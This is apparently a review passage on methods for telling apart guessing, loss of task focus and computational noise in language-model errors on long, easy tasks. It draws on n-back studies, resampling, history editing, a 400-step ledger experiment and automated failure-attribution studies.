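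*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains how lapses limit accuracy. Suppose a person lapses on a share λ (lambda) of trials and guesses between two options when that happens. If *p* is the person's accuracy on the other trials, overall accuracy is:

(1 − λ)*p* + λ/2

With a lapse rate of 10%, accuracy can't rise above 95%, however easy the choice is.

Models U and F would differ in the same way. U should almost always be right when asked for famous birth years such as Einstein's, while F would still give the year of death 40% of the time. A tester could also put equally easy questions at several points in a long text. If errors became more common later in the text, missing knowledge could not explain the increase.

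Some researchers fit the lapse rate alongside other sources of error. *A Low-Level Perceptual Correlate of Behavioral and Clinical Deficits in ADHD* uses each person's choices to estimate their tendency to favour one option, the variability of their perception, and their lapse rate. Dividing a model's errors into bias and variance does not separate out lapses. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that researchers who add a lapse rate may mistake poor judgement for carelessness, though those who leave it out may make the opposite mistake.

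Errors on easy trials don't always come from inattention either. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, had rats judge whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats' lapse rate averaged 21% with clicks, 17% with flashes and 6% with both. To test whether two signals held the rats' attention better, the researchers added trials with both signals in which the flashes always came at close to 12.5 per second, so they were just as noticeable but gave no useful information. If inattention caused the lapses, the rats should have lapsed as often on these trials as when both signals were informative. Their choices better fitted a model in which uncertain rats sometimes explore the less promising option, which predicts more lapses when the flashes are uninformative.

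That model of exploration uses the softmax, as language models do. A language model that samples at random will occasionally write an unlikely answer to an easy question, even if it is following the task. Experiments that measure lost focus with easy questions should therefore use greedy decoding.

### Models that switched tasks

Some real models have behaved like model F. In the *n*-back task, a person sees a sequence of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did badly when *n* was 2 or 3, and concluded that the model had a limited working memory, much like people's. Hu and Lewis (*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, 2024) had models also write out the earlier letter, which let them check which task each answer fitted.

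On the 2-back task, Gemma 2 27B named the right letter 57% of the time. It followed the instruction at first, but about halfway through the 24 letters its answers started to fit the 1-back task more often. Qwen 1.5 14B was right only 9% of the time. Nearly all its answers fitted the 1-back task from the start, so it never followed the instruction, rather than losing track of it partway through. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

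Hu and Lewis also planted 1-back answers in Gemma's history. The more they planted, the more Gemma favoured the 1-back task afterwards, so its own earlier errors may explain the drift better than the length of the text. A later result fits this explanation. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the task but always showed them correct answers to the earlier letters. The models' answers fitted a different task best in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and *n*, all with small models and *n* of at least 4. The two studies used different models and answer formats, so they aren't a clean comparison.

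### Seven tests

The table shows the result to expect from each test if the model is guessing, if it has lost track of the task, or if small errors build up while it carries out the right task. Raju and Netrapalli proposed the third cause, computational noise.

| Test | Guessing | Loss of task focus | Computational noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact in a separate conversation (a probe question) | Wrong, or different each time | Right | Right |
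| Measure uncertainty at the first wrong token | Spread over several answers | Can be low, if the model is sure of its answer to another task | No clear prediction |
| Use greedy decoding | Errors remain where a wrong answer ranks first | Errors remain | Errors remain |
| Resample from the prefix before the error | Various answers, sometimes the right one | Usually the same departure from the task | Similar slips |
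| Correct the earlier errors in the history | Later errors remain | Later errors remain, if length is the cause | Later errors remain |
| Remind the model of the task | Accuracy stays the same | Fewer errors | Accuracy stays the same |
| Put filler as long as the original text before the same item | As many errors as without filler | More errors than without filler | More errors than without filler |

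Two of the tests check for other causes. Greedy decoding prevents errors from unlucky sampling, and correcting the history prevents errors caused by earlier errors.

All seven tests can mislead. A right answer to a probe question may be a lucky guess, as with the yes-or-no probes about pairs of scientists. Uncertainty can look too low if post-training has concentrated the probability on one guess, or too high if the model knows the answer but has lost track of the question. Greedy decoding can still give different answers to the same prompt on a commercial server.

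The uncertainty test and resampling also need a recognisable first error. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of a model's failed solutions contained a false equation that the method could locate, and in about half of those, that error was in the first step. Therefore, at most 16% of the failures had any correct working before the first error.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took two small Qwen3 models' wrong solutions to hard maths problems and resampled continuations from many points in each. In more than half of the solutions, hardly any continuations succeeded, even from the beginning. In some others, continuations could still succeed from every point. In the rest, success became rare partway through, typically at a step about 70% to 75% of the way.

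This method finds the step where a solution became hard to rescue, but it doesn't show why. The step could contain a guess, a forgotten condition or an arithmetic mistake. Small samples also make the result less reliable. If a model would succeed from some point 20% of the time, eight attempts from there will all fail about 17% of the time. Reading the model's confidence from its internal activity takes less compute, but it was a poor substitute. With the larger model, it missed 81% of the solutions that had a fatal step.

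The answer also depends on what counts as the decisive step. *HPFA* (2026) defines a root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to a right answer once the model rewrites everything after it. If the model would often succeed on a second attempt at the whole problem, the root cause may be the first step, even if nothing was wrong with it. Subhnil and colleagues would place the decisive step much later in the same solution.

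Resampling can help distinguish unlucky draws from errors where the model ranks a wrong answer first. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) studied 1,423 problems that small reasoning models had failed at least once. Resampling was enough for 43%. For another 37%, resampling mostly failed, but an intervention worked better. One such intervention mixed the model's token scores with those of its earlier, pretrained version, which can change which token ranks first. Nothing they tried solved the remaining 20%.

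### Changing what an agent remembers

Editing the history is harder with an agent, because its past actions have changed files or accounts as well as the text. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) warns that if researchers repair the history but not the damage, the history no longer matches the actual state of those files or accounts. The paper cites an experiment in which coding agents were given a series of bugs to fix. They fixed 58.9% when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each bug, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the code their own earlier work had produced.

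The apparent source of a planted error also affects how often models correct it. In another experiment, researchers moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or a memory store. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A test that plants an error in a tool's output may therefore underestimate the harm done by an agent's own mistakes.

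Restoring an agent's situation exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from copies of each state. The copies agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Researchers should therefore compare an edited run with an unedited run restored in the same way, and check the unedited run against the original. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences change a model's behaviour.

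### Looking inside the model

Adding irrelevant text can't separate loss of focus from computational noise, because it should make both worse. Gong tried to separate two similar explanations for *n*-back errors by looking inside the models. Attention may fail to find the right letter, or it may find the letter but other letters interfere when the model uses it.

Gong checked where the most important attention operations pointed when a model overlooked a match. With *n* from 2 to 4, these operations missed the right position in only 7% to 16% of such errors. Sharpening attention hardly helped. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved the models' ability to tell matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 cases, and the median gain was about twelve times as large as the best gain from sharpening.

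For this task, the results favour interference. But the method requires access to the model's internal values, and the experimenter has to know the right letter in advance. It also can't detect a change of task that leaves the model's attention unchanged.

### A ledger with 400 easy steps

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) combined several of the tests on one long, easy task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it received a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. It had to write a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model used greedy decoding and wrote no reasoning, and its answers stayed in the context, including the wrong ones.

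Serval scored each component separately. An earlier version of the scoring gave each line only one label, and counter errors took priority over errors in the code or sum. Once the counter was wrong, it usually stayed wrong, so the labels hid other errors on the same lines. In one set of runs, they hid 22 of 44 errors in codes and sums.

Separate scoring also made it possible to measure each component's hazard, the chance of its first error at a given step. The hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the later steps being harder, rather than from the model losing track. Codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps were no harder to recognise later on, and the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors came from codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps,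 which the design placed late in the task, and from new codes that the model wrongly called duplicates.

The counter only requires adding one to the number on the previous line. The model made no counter errors in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs. A repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Errors in the codes and sums did not clearly increase, so the model was still reading each new record. It also kept writing a number in the right place, so it seems to have remembered the instruction to keep a count but lost the count's value.

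In the next experiment, Serval used no irrelevant text and added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. This is partly correct behavior, since the task requires the model to continue from its previous count. When each later message began with the correct value ("last valid counter = N"), the model returned to the right count in every run, usually within one step.

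The last experiment tested the same reminder against repeated irrelevant text over 200 steps.

| Text before each record | Runs in which the counter failed |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block, then the exact count | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block, then neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |

The neutral text shows that added length alone does not explain why the reminder helped. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs with an error in this condition, 5 never recovered the right count and 4 recovered it but lost it again.

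This reminder contains nearly the whole answer, because the model only has to add one to the number it gives. It may have restored the model's focus, or it may have supplied the value the model had lost. A reminder to keep counting, without the number, would be a better test of focus. Serval came close to this in a separate set of runs by repeating the rules before every step, with no irrelevant text. The counter still failed in 6 of 8 runs, though it had never failed without inserted text. Inserting almost any text may disturb the regular pattern of lines the model was continuing, which is a problem for every test that uses a reminder.

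The results come from one small model, compressed to save memory, on a trivial counting task. Among larger versions run without inserted text, the one with 14 billion parameters made no counter errors, but the one with 32 billion made them in 2 of 20 runs. A model that keeps a simple count reliably may still fail to carry forward harder values. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where each step required a lookup and a larger sum, models made errors without any irrelevant text.

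### Asking another model what went wrong

Experiments like these take many runs, so researchers often have another model read a failed attempt and label the mistake. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *PetriBench*. Their test uses Petri nets, which are diagrams in which markers move between places according to fixed rules. A typical task is to find the smallest number of moves that brings a given number of markers to one place.

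GPT-5.6 Sol, which could run a program that computes how each net behaves, labelled the earliest mistake in 2,960 failed answers from models at various effort settings. The five labels were misreading or misapplying the rules, searching too little, drawing an invalid conclusion, counting wrongly, and giving a final answer that didn't match the reasoning. At higher reasoning effort, there were fewer search, inference and counting mistakes, but the number of rule mistakes stayed nearly the same. This suggests that rule mistakes have a different cause, which more reasoning does little to fix.

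This conclusion is weaker because Koussios and colleagues took at most three failures for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and type of answer. Suppose that more effort cuts a model's failures on one kind of question from 60 to 15, and a third are misread rules both times. The misreadings fall from 20 to 5, but a sample of three failures would contain about one in each case. The data are therefore better evidence for the claim that misread rules made up a larger share of the failures at high effort than for the claim that they were equally common.

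The labels may also be wrong, and Koussios and colleagues say there were too many to check them all by hand. They are somewhat reassured that the labeller found no invalid conclusions about a net's general properties in the two tasks that don't require such conclusions. But this is a fairly weak check, because the labeller could see which task it was reading.

Without a program to check the facts, current models often misidentify where an attempt failed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the failing step marked in advance in each transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right step in 51% of transcripts that averaged 9 steps, but in only 25% of those that averaged 29. Claude Opus 5 was right in 51% and 36%, respectively.

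Finding the right step still wouldn't establish the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labelling a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of teams of agents in which poor checking was also common in *successful* runs. Labelling the successful runs as well would reveal such cases. Their own analysis of attacks on agents shows a related problem. About 85% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but about 85% of the labelled tasks used that route too. The figure is therefore little help in judging which route is more dangerous.

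Labels are still useful for choosing what to test. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) found that models gradually fell into repetitive checking on logic puzzles that had a solution, but used the wrong procedure from the start on puzzles that had none. A well-timed reminder might help with the repetitive checking but would probably come too late to prevent the wrong procedure. The study's categories depend on a tagger that reads the visible text, so any mistakes the tagger makes carry over into them.

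### Testing the list of scientists

In the running example, the model must leave out any scientist whose birth year it is unsure of. Suppose the first error is at item 14, where the model includes a little-known astronomer and gives the wrong year. As in the ledger, it helps to score separately whether the name belongs in the list, whether the year is right, and whether the entries are in order.

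The tester could first ask for the astronomer's birth year in 30 new conversations. If the answers vary, the model probably doesn't know the year and should have left the name out. The year was a guess, but that doesn't explain why the model broke the instruction. To find out, the tester could give the model the same doubtful name as a candidate at item 3 and at item 14, with and without a reminder. The reminder should repeat the instruction without mentioning the astronomer or any year. These results are invented:

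| Text before the entry | Doubtful name included at item 3 | Doubtful name included at item 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 10% | 50% |
| Neutral sentence | 10% | 50% |
| Reminder of the instruction | 5% | 10% |

The comparison with item 3 matters because a reminder may only make the model stricter everywhere. If it halved the rate of doubtful names at both positions, the rate at item 14 would fall to 25%. A fall to 10% suggests that the reminder also restored something that had weakened further down the list.

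The tester would still need to find out whether length or content had weakened it. If replacing the first 13 entries with equally long filler leaves the rate at 50%, length is the more likely cause. If the rate falls, something in the entries probably encouraged the model to include the name. Item 14 is the first error, so there is no earlier bad guess to correct. But 13 confident entries in a row may have set a pattern of never leaving anyone out, and replacing them with any filler would also remove that pattern.

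Supplying the missing fact distinguished model U from model F, but it can't separate the causes here. If the prompt gives the astronomer's birth year, the model is no longer unsure of it, so the name belongs in the list. That one change removes both the wrong year and the broken instruction. The entry was wrong because the model didn't know the year and also failed to leave the name out. Fixing either problem would have prevented the error, so the error has no single cause.

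A single run also can't always show whether an error came from uncertainty or loss of focus. If the probabilities at item 14 are spread over several years, the model may be uncertain about the birth year, or it may have mixed up birth and death. Asking for each date separately shows what the model can retrieve in a short conversation, but not what it could retrieve at that point in the list.

Testers of commercial models may not be able to see the probabilities or replay a run exactly. They can still compare many runs with and without a reminder in the prompt, but this shows the reminder's average effect, not the cause of a particular error.
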